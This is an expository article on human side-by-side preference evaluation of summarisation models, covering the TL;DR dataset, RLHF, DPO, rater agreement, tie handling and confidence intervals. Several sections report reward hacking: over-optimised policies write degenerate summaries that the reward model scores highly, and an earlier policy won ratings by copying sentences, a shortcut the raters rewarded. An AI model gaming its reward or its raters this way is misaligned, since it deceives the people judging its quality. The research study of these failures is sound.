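# Side-by-side human preference evaluation of summarisation models and its limits

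## Why summaries from aligned models are compared side by side

Side-by-side preference evaluation is a way of testing language models that write summaries. A human rater reads a text and two summaries of it, then says which summary is better. Researchers gather many such choices and report the share that one model wins, called the preference rate or, in many papers, the win rate. Alignment methods train a model towards outputs people want, and when researchers apply these methods to summarisation, they usually measure success by the preference rate.

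*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a comparison of two summaries of a post from a Reddit wedding-planning forum. The writer's mother left when she was 14. On Friday she is due to look at dresses with her future mother-in-law, and she fears that she will break down over not having a mother and give offence. She is also struggling to get her bridal party together. Summary A describes her as doubting whether to try on dresses at all, which she never says, and doubting that the bridal party can get things done. Summary B is accurate but misses most of the post, mentioning only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four raters chose A and three chose B.

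The researchers picked this pair out of ten because it was hard, so raters split less often in general than they did here. But in every comparison, the summaries may differ in several ways at once, and the rater gives a single answer. This method is slow and expensive, and researchers settled on it largely because cheaper tests gave wrong results.

### The training methods and the TL;DR dataset

All the methods start from a language model that has already learned to predict the next word over a very large body of text.

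Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual baseline, trains that model further to imitate summaries written by people. According to Stiennon and colleagues, its weakness is that the training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym, and it rewards imitating bad examples as well as good ones.

A reward model is a separate model that takes a post and a summary and returns a number, $r$. It learns from raters' comparisons of summaries, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers summary $y_1$ to summary $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $x$ is the post and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, this probability is 50%, and if $y_1$'s reward is higher by 1, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability of the choices raters made.

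Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the summariser, which the literature calls the policy. The policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually PPO, proximal policy optimisation) shifts the policy towards higher scores. The full quantity it maximises is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)},$$

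where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to summary $y$. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. It keeps the policy close to the kind of summary on which the reward model learned to score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. The best policy for the RLHF objective has a known formula in terms of the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, as $\beta \log (\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the post. That term cancels when two summaries of the same post are compared, so one can train the policy directly on the comparisons. Each step raises the probability of the summary the rater chose relative to the one they rejected,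 and the step is larger where the policy currently ranks the pair the wrong way round.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the RLHF procedure, but a language model makes the training comparisons instead of people. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested a version where the labelling model read a post and two summaries, and the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2" became the label. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the order affected the answer. They estimated that this cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

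The standard dataset for testing all of these is TL;DR. Reddit users often end a long post with a short version marked TL;DR, for "too long; didn't read". Webis (2017), a German research group, collected about four million of these posts with their summaries, dating from 2006 to 2016. The poster's own TL;DR serves as the reference summary. Most alignment work uses a smaller version filtered by Stiennon and colleagues. They removed duplicates and kept only posts from forums that a general reader could follow, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). This left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of which concern relationships.

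Stiennon and colleagues avoided training on the more familiar collection of CNN and Daily Mail news articles because copying an article's first three sentences already beat the reference summaries there, which left little room to demonstrate a better method. The TL;DR references are also flawed. According to the dataset's card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, some users write a TL;DR to ask for help or pass judgement instead of to summarise, so the reference is sometimes not really a summary of the post.

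### Why word overlap failed

ROUGE, long the dominant measure in summarisation, scores a model's summary by its word overlap with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. ROUGE takes little computation and is easy to reproduce. But it penalises good paraphrases, barely penalises a summary that swaps who did what to whom, and ignores the source text.

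Stiennon and colleagues sampled pairs of summaries from the same model and measured how often raters chose the one with the higher ROUGE score. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was about 57% for pairs from SFT models and about 50% for pairs from their larger RLHF model, so ROUGE did not help predict which of the RLHF model's summaries people would choose.

Part of that drop comes from harder comparisons. Raters agreed with each other on only about 60% of the RLHF pairs, against roughly 70% of the SFT pairs. Their choices on the RLHF pairs were still partly predictable. The larger reward model matched them 62% of the time, and picking the longer summary matched them 56% of the time. Picking the summary to which an SFT model gave the higher probability did slightly worse than guessing.

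ROUGE also failed at comparing models trained with different methods. With the sampling settings used in the main evaluation, the RLHF models scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the SFT models, although raters clearly preferred the RLHF summaries.

Newer automatic measures narrowed the gap less than hoped. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) tested ROUGE, several measures built on pretrained language models, and ChatGPT on human TL;DR comparisons. They predicted between 50% and 62% of the raters' choices. Language models have since become much better judges, but when the field chose its measure, there was no cheap substitute for asking people.

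### Why the training reward cannot be the final measure

The reward model trained during RLHF offers another possible measure, since it can score every summary and predicts raters' choices better than ROUGE does. However, the policy's average reward is not enough to evaluate it, because the policy was trained to maximise that reward. Where the reward model overrates certain summaries, training makes the policy more likely to produce them.

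Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training a series of policies against one of their earlier reward models, with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the SFT model. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. The rate at which they preferred the policy's summaries rose with light optimisation but fell with more, even as the reward model kept predicting gains. Eventually, the reward became anti-correlated with raters' preferences. The most heavily optimised policies wrote bizarre summaries. One, for a post about a colleague who watches Netflix all day, begins "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It roughly conveys the gist of the post, but raters would not consider it good. The same stock phrases also recur in summaries of quite different posts.

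This is over-optimisation of a reward model. Mapping it with people is expensive, since each point on the curve needs many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a large "gold" reward model stand in for the raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, and they then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

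$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, with $\beta$ unrelated to the penalty weight above. The score climbs, peaks, and is back where it started at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. A gold model is not a person, so the constants say little about human raters. The shape is the one Stiennon and colleagues had found with real ones.

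DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to DPO-type methods, using preference rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, and finds the same rise and fall.

Collecting more comparisons to train the reward model helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with current models and up to 300,000 comparisons, on general prompts rather than summaries. The achievable gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence allowed. By this formula, multiplying the number of comparisons by ten extends the useful range of $K$ by about 2.3 units, whatever the starting number. A policy's score from the reward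 model used to train it therefore still needs an outside check, which in practice has meant new comparisons of the finished policy's outputs.

### The result that made the preference rate standard

Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to compare model summaries with the reference summaries, and later papers built on their main result. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to the reference summaries 61% of the time. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and 1.3 billion was small even in 2020. For an SFT model ten times that size, raters preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 43% of the time.

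Both rates are against the reference summaries, not from a direct comparison of the two models. The 43% can therefore be judged against the 50% expected from an SFT model that had learned to imitate the references perfectly, since raters could not tell its summaries from the references. Making an SFT model larger brings it closer to 50%, but nothing in the training objective pushes it higher. The RLHF model exceeded 50%, and a larger RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, winning about 65% of the time even after a correction for its longer summaries.

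The SFT models learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written, while the RLHF models also learned from roughly 65,000 comparisons by paid and carefully instructed raters. The team could not put the same effort into collecting excellent example summaries for SFT. The result shows that this RLHF pipeline beat ordinary SFT on this dataset, but not how much of the gap better examples would have closed.

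Later papers adopted both the dataset and the measure. Rafailov and colleagues reported about 61% for DPO and 57% for RLHF with PPO, against reference summaries and with GPT-4 as the judge. Lee and colleagues reported 71% for RLAIF and 73% for RLHF, against an SFT model and with human raters, and the difference was not statistically significant. The two papers' figures can't be compared directly because they used different baselines and judges.

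### Training data, final test and summary quality

Researchers use comparisons as training data for a reward model or for DPO, and as the final test of the policy. Papers tend to report the test result as a fact about summary quality. Lee and colleagues, for instance, define the win rate as a measure of the "end-to-end quality" of two policies, and compute it by counting which summaries raters preferred.

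The wedding post shows why it helps to distinguish comparisons used as training data from those used in a final test. In training, a pair like that would normally go to a single rater, because Stiennon and colleagues wanted as many labelled pairs as possible. An odd choice does little harm there, since the reward model is fitted to tens of thousands of choices together. In a final test, the same choice adds one win to one method's total, and the concern is whether these are the right raters and posts to use. Neither use determines whether a summary with a false statement is better than one that leaves out most of the post. Stiennon and colleagues took quality to mean how faithfully the summary conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. They hired raters to approximate that standard, but the raters' choices can depart from it.

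*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier attempt that failed. A policy was trained on TL;DR posts with 60,000 human labels, and raters preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 96% of the time. But the policy had mostly learned to copy, and 71% of the sentences it produced on TL;DR came whole from the post. Accuracy could explain the preference, because copied sentences are usually true. The researchers found 26 of 30 of the policy's summaries accurate, against 8 of 30 from the SFT baseline. But raters also preferred the first three sentences of the post to the reference summary 97% of the time, and it is hard to believe that the opening of a Reddit post is nearly always the better summary. The researchers suspected that raters were checking for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy.

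The final test could not have exposed this, because its raters came from the same company as those who had supplied the training data and followed the same instructions. Ziegler and colleagues called this way of testing "perilous". It shows that the policy has learned to please those raters, including by exploiting any shortcuts they take. For the 2020 study, the team trained its raters closely, until they agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. These raters gave poor marks to summaries copied from the start of a TL;DR post, more or less reversing the earlier verdict. The comparison is inexact, because they scored a more tightly filtered set of posts and used a rating scale instead of comparing pairs.

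## How a single judgement is made and how far raters agree

A preference rate is an average of individual choices, so it depends on how raters make each choice. Stiennon and colleagues described their procedure in unusual detail, and other researchers have since reanalysed the resulting comparisons.

### The rating procedure

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. New raters came from a freelancing site and two labelling companies. They did paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

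Before comparing two summaries, a rater read them without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This step exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story could resolve without noticing. The rater then compared the two on a 9-point scale, from confidence that A was better to confidence that B was. Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, sampled 5,000 of these comparisons, in which raters had called the winner "definitely" better about 30% of the time and only "possibly" better about 26% of the time.

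The instructions described a good summary as a shorter text that serves the same purpose as the post and conveys the same information. They listed six criteria, with the weightiest first:

1. Essence: is the summary a good representation of the post?
2. Clarity: is it easy to read, with its ideas clearly expressed?
3. Accuracy: does it contain the same information as the post?
4. Purpose: does it serve the same purpose?
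5. Conciseness: is it short and to the point?
6. Style: does it match the style of the post?

There was no rule for trading one criterion against another. Raters were supposed to pick that up through practice and feedback.

Between 10% and 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement and show raters where they differed from others. The researchers occasionally did the same comparisons themselves, and they dismissed the weakest raters. Because they worried that raters' standards might drift over the months, they included some comparisons of SFT summaries with reference summaries in most batches and tracked how often raters preferred one kind to the other. That share stayed roughly constant. The check is sensible, but it would not detect a change in standards that didn't affect this preference.

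### Design choices

Other teams have set up the same basic task differently, and some of these choices change the result.

Some tasks let raters call a tie when they see no difference between two summaries, while others require a choice. A tie option spares raters from inventing a preference, but they use it at very different rates. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, individual tie rates ranged from zero to about 26%, and raters who called more ties agreed less with the group. Analysts must also decide how to count ties in the preference rate.

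Some teams show raters several outputs at once and ask for a ranking. This is efficient, since a full ranking of five summaries yields ten pairs, but it is harder for raters. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) had six trained raters first pick the best of five summaries, then rank as many of the top summaries as they wished. The average kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, fell from 0.59 to 0.46. But the ranking task also used an unfamiliar interface, and kappa rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, so ranking probably explains only part of the drop.

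Raters' judgements can depend heavily on what they read alongside the summaries. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, found a correlation close to zero between human evaluations that compared summaries with the source text and those that compared them with a reference summary. Large language models without task-specific training did better than smaller fine-tuned models when raters saw the source, and worse when they saw the reference. When raters saw the source, their judgements also closely followed their general preferences for certain kinds of summary, regardless of what the source contained. Judging against a reference keeps raters to specific content, but it also penalises good summaries that select different facts. For TL;DR, where the references are often poor, showing the post is the more defensible choice.

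Randomising which summary comes first takes almost no effort and guards against bias towards one position. It may matter little for human raters. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators did not tend to choose either the first or the second response, whereas Lee and colleagues found an order effect in a language model.

Raters may be crowd workers, experts or trained outsiders. Crowd workers are fast: *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) cites a project that collected 7,000 annotations from a crowdsourcing platform in one day, then needed about ten days to get 4,200 from three students. But crowd workers can be unreliable, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which crowd annotations had almost no correlation with expert ones. The "experts" in this literature are usually people with experience in summarisation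 or language-processing research, and Dai and colleagues object that they may not notice the errors that matter to real readers. Stiennon and colleagues instead trained outsiders to match their own judgement, so the raters' agreement with them partly measures how well the training worked.

### What one answer records

An analysis of preference rates usually keeps only whether A or B won. That result is a relative, overall verdict under one set of instructions, and a different question might have produced a different winner. It does not measure how good either summary was. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a pair in the same TL;DR data where all 22 raters chose the same summary. The vote shows a wide gap between the two, but the winner could still be mediocre.

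The verdict also doesn't show why a rater chose one summary over the other. For the wedding-planning post, four raters chose the broader but inaccurate summary A, and three chose the accurate but narrow summary B. Summary A is arguably better on essence, the first criterion, because it mentions both the dresses and the bridal party. Summary B is better on accuracy, the third. It is probably also better on conciseness and style, because it is shorter and keeps the writer's own phrase about a "blubbering baby", but these criteria carry the least weight. A rater who follows the order of the list can reasonably choose A. Another might think that A misrepresents the post's essence too, because it includes doubts the writer never expressed, and choose B without breaking any instruction.

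One rater chosen at random from these seven would have preferred A with a probability of 57%. Taking the majority of three raises this only to 63%. Neither method would show that the choice was between coverage and accuracy, but the team's separate scoring task, in which raters scored each summary out of seven on several qualities, would have. Its instructions cap accuracy at 5 for a summary with any unsupported statement, and describe a summary that scores 4 for coverage as missing at least one important piece of information.

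### What drives the choices

A single choice comes without a reason, but thousands of choices together can show which features tend to win. To find these features in their 5,000 comparisons, Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 and simple text measures to tag each summary with features such as "fluent", "no invented facts" or "very long". When raters preferred one summary, each of its features scored a win over each feature of the other summary, and features that both shared cancelled out. A Bradley–Terry model then used these wins to estimate a strength for each feature.

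The strongest feature was serving the same purpose as the post (0.074), followed by being unambiguous (0.059), matching the post's style (0.050) and fluency (0.043). High coverage of the source came fifth. Having no invented facts came seventh (0.038), just ahead of being very long. Having many invented facts was the weakest feature (0.007), and several off-topic facts, minimal coverage and short length also scored low. Having a single invented fact was in neither the top ten nor the bottom ten, a first sign that overall preferences can fail to reflect factual errors.

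This order differs from the one in the instructions, where purpose came fourth and style last, but that doesn't show that raters ignored their instructions. The features are correlated, so a summary that misses the post's purpose is often bad in other ways, and the method attributes the effect of all these flaws to purpose. GPT-4's tagging was also imperfect. When the researchers checked it by hand, it was right 89% of the time about invented facts and 83% of the time about whether a fact was on topic. Raters dislike summaries that are too short, go off topic or contain many invented facts. This bottom part of the ranking is easier to trust because it held up across the researchers' datasets.

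### How often raters agree

Stiennon and colleagues counted two people as agreeing if they chose the same summary, however confident they were. The researchers left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, which probably raises the reported agreement somewhat.

| Who was compared | On which comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with researchers | Pairs from the smaller SFT model | 77% (± 2) |
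| Researchers with each other | Pairs from the smaller SFT model | 73% (± 4) |
| Raters with each other | Training comparisons | 72% |
| Raters with each other | Main evaluation against references | 73% (± 2) |
| Raters with researchers | Main evaluation against references | 73% (± 3) |

The raters seem to agree with the researchers more than the researchers agree among themselves, but the difference is within the margin of error.

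Raters' agreement with the researchers varied widely around the averages, from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons (two summaries sampled from the same RLHF policy) to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest (an SFT summary against a reference). This range reflects both skill and difficulty, but difficulty clearly matters by itself, since the researchers' agreement with each other also ranged from about 65% to 80%.

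On training pairs that enough raters had judged, the majority vote of three raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater.

Raters also agree at about this level on texts other than Reddit posts and on models newer than those of 2020. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found 71.4% agreement among experts comparing 5,651 pairs of research reports.

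### What disagreement does to the preference rate

Suppose that every pair has one true order, and that each rater gets it wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.73,$$

which gives $e \approx 0.16$. Now suppose one method's summary is truly better on a share $p$ of posts. Raters choose it when it is better and they are right, or when it is worse and they are wrong. The rate they report is therefore

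$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = 0.5 + (1-2e)(p-0.5).$$

If raters make errors in 16% of judgements, a method's measured lead over 50% is about a third smaller than its true lead. For example, a method that is truly better 70% of the time wins about 64% of the comparisons.

The error rate can't be the same for every pair. Gooding and Mansoor found another pair that split raters 11 to 11, which a uniform 16% error rate would produce only about twice in 10,000 tries. Errors must be more common on close pairs. At the extreme, 46% of pairs could be obvious to everyone and the other 54% could be coin flips. Raters would still agree 73% of the time, but a true win rate of 70% would appear as 59%. However, a majority of three raters would then match a researcher no more often than a single rater does. In the training data, Stiennon and colleagues observed a rise from 72% for a single rater to 77% for a majority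 of three, close to the 78% that a uniform error rate predicts. The 64% win rate implied by a uniform error rate is therefore probably more accurate than 59%.

The shrinkage gets worse as summaries become harder to tell apart. On pairs from the larger RLHF model, where raters agreed only about 60% of the time, the same calculation gives an error rate of 28%, so two strong methods can look closer in quality than they are.

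By the same arithmetic, a model can match an expert more often than two experts match each other. If experts agree 71.4% of the time and err independently, a model that always gave the true order would match a single expert about 83% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* makes the common mistake of treating that 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model that predicts the experts' choices.

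Taking the majority vote of three raters on every pair would triple the cost but cut the error rate from 16% to about 7%, so the true 70% would appear as 67%. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which measured the reliability of preference ratings, found that moderate consistency required at least three or four raters per item, and that even with about nine, ratings of text fell just short of good consistency.

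None of this helps with errors that raters share. Independent errors pull a preference rate towards 50% but do not change which method is ahead. If most raters use the same shortcut, the wrong method can win, and adding raters with the same habit makes the wrong result look more certain. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that their raters were using such a shortcut when they rewarded copying.

Results can also vary without any mistake by raters, because a model can write a different summary each time it runs. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, showed raters five pairs of summaries of the same text, each pair freshly sampled from the same two models. On 100 news articles, raters favoured the same model in all five pairs only 46% of the time, and they were least consistent where the two models' summaries were hard to distinguish. The 46% figure is compatible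 with a strong preference for one model, since a model with an 86% chance of winning each comparison would win all five only about 47% of the time, ignoring ties. Still, raters in a single comparison judge only two texts, and one of the models might have done better with another sample.

### Mistakes or differences in taste

The calculation above assumes that each pair has a correct order, which raters sometimes get wrong. Suppose instead that on every pair 84% of people prefer one summary and 16% prefer the other. Two raters drawn at random would again agree 73% of the time, so agreement figures alone cannot distinguish rater error from differences in taste. If the disagreement is taste, the observed 64% is how often people prefer that method's summaries, rather than an underestimate of a true 70%, and taking a majority vote on each pair would discard a real minority preference.

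Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreement between raters reflects individual preference. They examined two datasets of chatbot answers in which several people had judged each pair, and found clear disagreement on 39% of pairs in the first and 24% in the second. They then read samples of these pairs and sorted them by the cause of disagreement. More than three quarters involved things like length, format, complexity or an ambiguous request. Outright errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of the sampled pairs from the first dataset and 24% from the second.

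I'd be cautious here.

These causes of disagreement are open to doubt because they come from the researchers' own reading of the pairs. Two answers may differ in length, for example, but the raters may disagree because one rater skimmed. Chatbot requests also leave more room for taste than the task of judging summaries of fewer than 48 tokens against a list of criteria.

The most direct way to tell differences in taste from mistakes is to show the same rater the same pair again, because taste should be stable, while raters should often correct a mistake. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers to their own questions and repeated 75 of the judgements three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly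 better. The sample is tiny, the task wasn't summarisation, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. But if people contradict themselves this often, a good part of the disagreement between raters can be explained without differences in taste.

When the researchers on the Stiennon team discussed their comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. One would expect this if someone had missed a detail and a colleague pointed it out, but the researchers may also have given way to each other or settled on a shared standard.

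A third approach is to use pairs whose quality ranking is known in advance. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people compare outputs constructed to differ in quality, and they chose the one designed to be better 66.9% of the time. Either they made many mistakes or they judged quality by different criteria from the designers'.

Raters' explanations of their choices can be unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers secretly swapped four of the recorded choices made by each of 50 people comparing AI-written texts. Thirty-nine people detected none of the swaps, and some justified the answer they had rejected.

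The evidence so far suggests that raters disagree partly because their tastes differ and partly because their judgements are inconsistent, with inconsistency playing a larger part than the taste account allows. Measuring the two shares for summaries would require the same raters to judge the same summaries repeatedly, with enough judgements per person to show whether someone consistently favours, say, accuracy over coverage. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that in the widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

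## Computing the preference rate between two methods

The preference rate combines raters' votes into one number, whether the raters disagree because of taste or by mistake. The arithmetic is simple, but it involves choices that can lead two teams with the same votes to report rates 20 percentage points apart.

### The quantity and its estimate

The preference rate of method A over method B is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers A's summary to B's on a randomly chosen post. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define it for two policies as

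$$\mathcal{P}(\pi_A \succ \pi_B) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_A(\cdot \mid x),\; y' \sim \pi_B(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that a random person prefers summary $y$ of post $x$ to summary $y'$. The inner average is over the summaries that the two policies might write, and the outer average is over posts. A's rate over B and B's rate over A add up to 100%, so 50% means that neither method is preferred overall.

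A preference rate is defined for a particular set of posts and raters, and changing either can change the rate even when the models stay the same. The rate also depends on how a team samples summaries. The rates in Stiennon and colleagues' final evaluation describe the models at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token and so has just one summary per post.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that the preference rate is the only sensible measure of a model if preference data is all one has. They set two conditions. For a single post and a fixed pair of summaries, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's summary. Across posts and summaries, each case must count in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that only the preference rate, and variants that first apply an increasing function to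 each probability, satisfy both. The proof takes the preferences as given, so it doesn't show whether people prefer the better summary.

In practice, researchers estimate the rate from a sample. If $v_{ij}$ is 1 when rater $j$ chooses A's summary of post $i$ and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $N$ posts with $m_i$ raters on post $i$ is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} v_{ij}.$$

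This averages the votes on each post, then averages over posts. If every post has the same number of raters, the result is A's share of all votes. If not, pooling the votes gives extra weight to posts with more raters. The wedding-planning post, with seven raters, would count seven times as much as a post with one. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a system for rating AI agents, avoids this by entering each comparison once, however many people judged it.

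Estimating the preference rate does not require several raters per post. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Judging with Confidence* that the average vote on a pair is an unbiased estimate of the share of people who prefer one side, for any number of raters $m$, and that its variance is proportional to $1/m$. A single vote is a very noisy estimate for one post, but the noise averages out over hundreds of posts.

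### Averaging votes or counting majorities

Many teams reduce the votes on each post to a majority winner, then report the share of posts that each method won. Suppose three raters compare methods A and B on each of five posts, and A gets 3, 2, 2, 2 and 0 votes. A has 9 of the 15 votes, so averaging over all votes gives a preference rate of 60%. But A has the majority on four of the five posts, so counting majorities gives 80%.

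The two conventions can put different methods ahead. If A receives 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0 of the three votes on five posts, it gets 40% of the votes but wins 60% of the posts.

Majority counting also makes the result depend on how many raters the team hired. Suppose that on every post 60% of people would choose A's summary. The average vote is about 60% with any number of raters. A majority of three favours A on 65% of posts, a majority of nine on 73%, and a very large panel on nearly all of them. These majority figures are correct, but they measure how often a panel of a given size would side with A, rather than how often one person would.

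Whether to report the majority vote or the average depends partly on why raters disagree. A majority vote removes some independent mistakes but, as Li and colleagues object, it also erases real differences in taste. The evidence points to both mistakes and differences in taste, so the average is the safer headline figure. A team that reports majorities should at least give the number of raters.

When raters can call a tie, majority voting needs a rule for votes that produce no majority. In *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026), five raters per dialogue chose one system, the other or a tie, and the researchers recorded a 2:2:1 split as a tie.

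### Ties

Suppose A wins 45 of 100 comparisons, loses 35 and ties 20. There are three common ways to calculate its rate:

| Treatment of ties | A's rate | B's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them: wins / (wins + losses) | 56% | 44% |
| Split them: (wins + half of ties) / all | 55% | 45% |
| Count them as non-wins: wins / all | 45% | 35% |

All three ways of handling ties are in use. *RoVRM* (2024), which used GPT-4 as the judge, drops them. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, splits them. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents by their scores and averages over several opponents, counts a tie as a win for neither side. This choice makes little difference there because only 10 of 357 pairs of agents tied.

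Counting ties as non-wins gives the rate that is easiest to misread. In this example, A beat B by 45% to 35%, but a reader who sees only the 45% and takes 50% as the break-even point will conclude that A lost.

The difference between dropping and splitting is milder. If a share $t$ of comparisons are ties, splitting them multiplies the lead over 50% by $1 - t$. Here a lead of 6.25 points becomes 5. This changes how large the advantage looks but hardly changes the evidence that it exists, because both versions rest on the same 45 wins and 35 losses. In a standard test against 50%, either version gives a p-value of about 0.26. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if raters had no preference between the methods.)

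Ties are most frequent when the methods are close, which is when the way they are counted is most likely to affect the conclusion. Wilson Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbot answers. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models with plenty of votes, but 21.1% among pairs whose preference rate was within 10 points of 50%. Splitting ties instead of dropping them cut the tenth-percentile lead from 13.3 points to 10.5.

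A tie can also hide a judgement about quality. Raters in *CoArena* can mark both outputs as unacceptable. The system stores this as a separate label but treats it as a tie when comparing the agents, since the label favours neither. A preference rate calculated this way would be the same whether the tied outputs were all excellent or all useless.

### The margin of error

If each of $n$ posts gets one vote, the standard error of the rate is

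$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

and the usual 95% confidence interval is $\hat p \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$. A rate of 61% from 300 posts has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the interval runs from about 55% to 67%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error next to every score, along with the number of test items.

Stiennon and colleagues draw error bars of one standard error in each direction, which cover the true value only about 68% of the time. Roughly doubling the bars gives a 95% interval.

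The formula relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using with fewer than a few hundred data points. If A wins 10 comparisons out of 10, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, runs from 69% to 100%. The two methods differ much less for rates near 50%. With 55 wins out of 100, both give about 45% to 65%. Most preference rates between competing summarisers are near 50%, so the choice of formula usually matters less than whether the votes are independent.

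### Several votes on one post

Suppose three raters judge each of 300 posts, giving 900 votes. Using $n = 900$ in the formula overstates the evidence. If A's summary of a post is much better, all three raters will probably choose it, so the second and third votes add less information than votes on new posts would.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two raters' votes on the same post. With $m$ raters per post, the variance of the rate is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be with independent votes. The effective number of votes is therefore

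$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{900}{1 + 2 \times 0.4} = 500$$

for a correlation of 0.4. At a rate near 50%, the 95% interval widens from ±3.3 points to ±4.4.

A correlation of $\rho = 0.4$ between two raters is realistic. When the overall rate is near 50%, two raters agree with probability $(1+\rho)/2$, so 0.4 corresponds to 70% agreement, a little below the 73% that Stiennon and colleagues measured in their main evaluation.

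The same problem arises whenever test items come in groups. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. A simple fix for preference votes is to average the votes on each post, then calculate the standard error from the 300 averages. A bootstrap also works if it resamples whole posts. It draws 300 posts at random from the 300, allowing repeats, recalculates the rate, and does this thousands of times to measure how much the rate varies. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* describes a similar bootstrap that resamples whole dialogues.

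The formula also shows how to allocate a fixed number of votes. With a correlation of 0.4, 900 votes are equivalent to 900 independent votes if each is on a different post, 500 if three raters judge each post, and about 214 if nine do. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports the same pattern for machine translation, where rating more documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

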